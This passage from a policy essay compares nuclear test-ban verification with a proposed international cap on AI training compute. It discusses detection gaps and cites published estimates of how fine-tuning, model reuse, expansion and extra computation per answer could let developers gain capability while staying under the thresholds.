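Finding out what the chips had been doing would be harder. An operator who expected inspectors could stop the run and switch the same machines to legal work within minutes. With a few days' notice, the operator could remove the servers, although the power lines and cooling equipment would still show that something had been there. Radioactive xenon from a nuclear test fades over weeks whatever the host country does, but evidence of a training run lasts only if someone installed trustworthy logs or meters beforehand.

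### Working below the limit

The CTBT bans even experiments with a yield of 1.8 kilograms, but its network can identify only explosions of about 500 tons or more, which are nearly 280,000 times larger. A compute treaty would have a similar gap between what it bans and what outsiders can detect. MIRI's draft treaty, which cites the test bans as a precedent, has a main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The smallest site that outsiders can find fairly reliably has around 10,000 H100s, which could do 120 times that limit in a year.

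The compute gap is far narrower, but developers can do more important work within it. A state can't develop a thermonuclear weapon with 1.8-kilogram experiments, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was trained with only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both kinds of limit also leave room for improvement by other means. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) argues that the norm against testing impedes new and more advanced warheads, but laboratories can still run simulations and subcritical experiments. AI developers have more productive options. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four:

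| Method | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original computation |
| Reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one | Up to 10 times less training |
| Expansion | Adds parameters to a trained model and continues | 20–76% less training |
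| More computation per answer | Lets the model work longer on each question | 100–1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 100 times more training |

By these estimates, a model trained with a permitted 10²⁴ FLOP could sometimes match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP if it generated much longer answers. The estimates are rough because most of the experiments behind them were designed for another purpose.

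Fine-tuning is the closest parallel to permitted weapon work. Pistillo and Villalobos report a common view that it mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, much as a subcritical experiment helps maintain an existing warhead. But a weapon designer eventually needs a full test, which the ban forbids, to trust a very different design, while an AI developer can test an improved model by giving it problems to solve and then use it without taking any forbidden step.

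A treaty could also count training done after the main run. The EU's AI Act already counts cumulative training computation, and MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this later training. Eight H100s, which fit in a single server, could reach that limit in a year. No distant sensor could check compliance with it, just as none can check compliance with the ban on the smallest nuclear experiments.

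Some drafts also limit the size of the computer. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that forbids any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, or about 10,000 H100s at top speed. That is close to the size outsiders can find, so they could check this limit from a distance more easily than a limit on training runs, at least where nobody was hiding the site. The limit would not stop anyone from improving an existing model on a smaller cluster.
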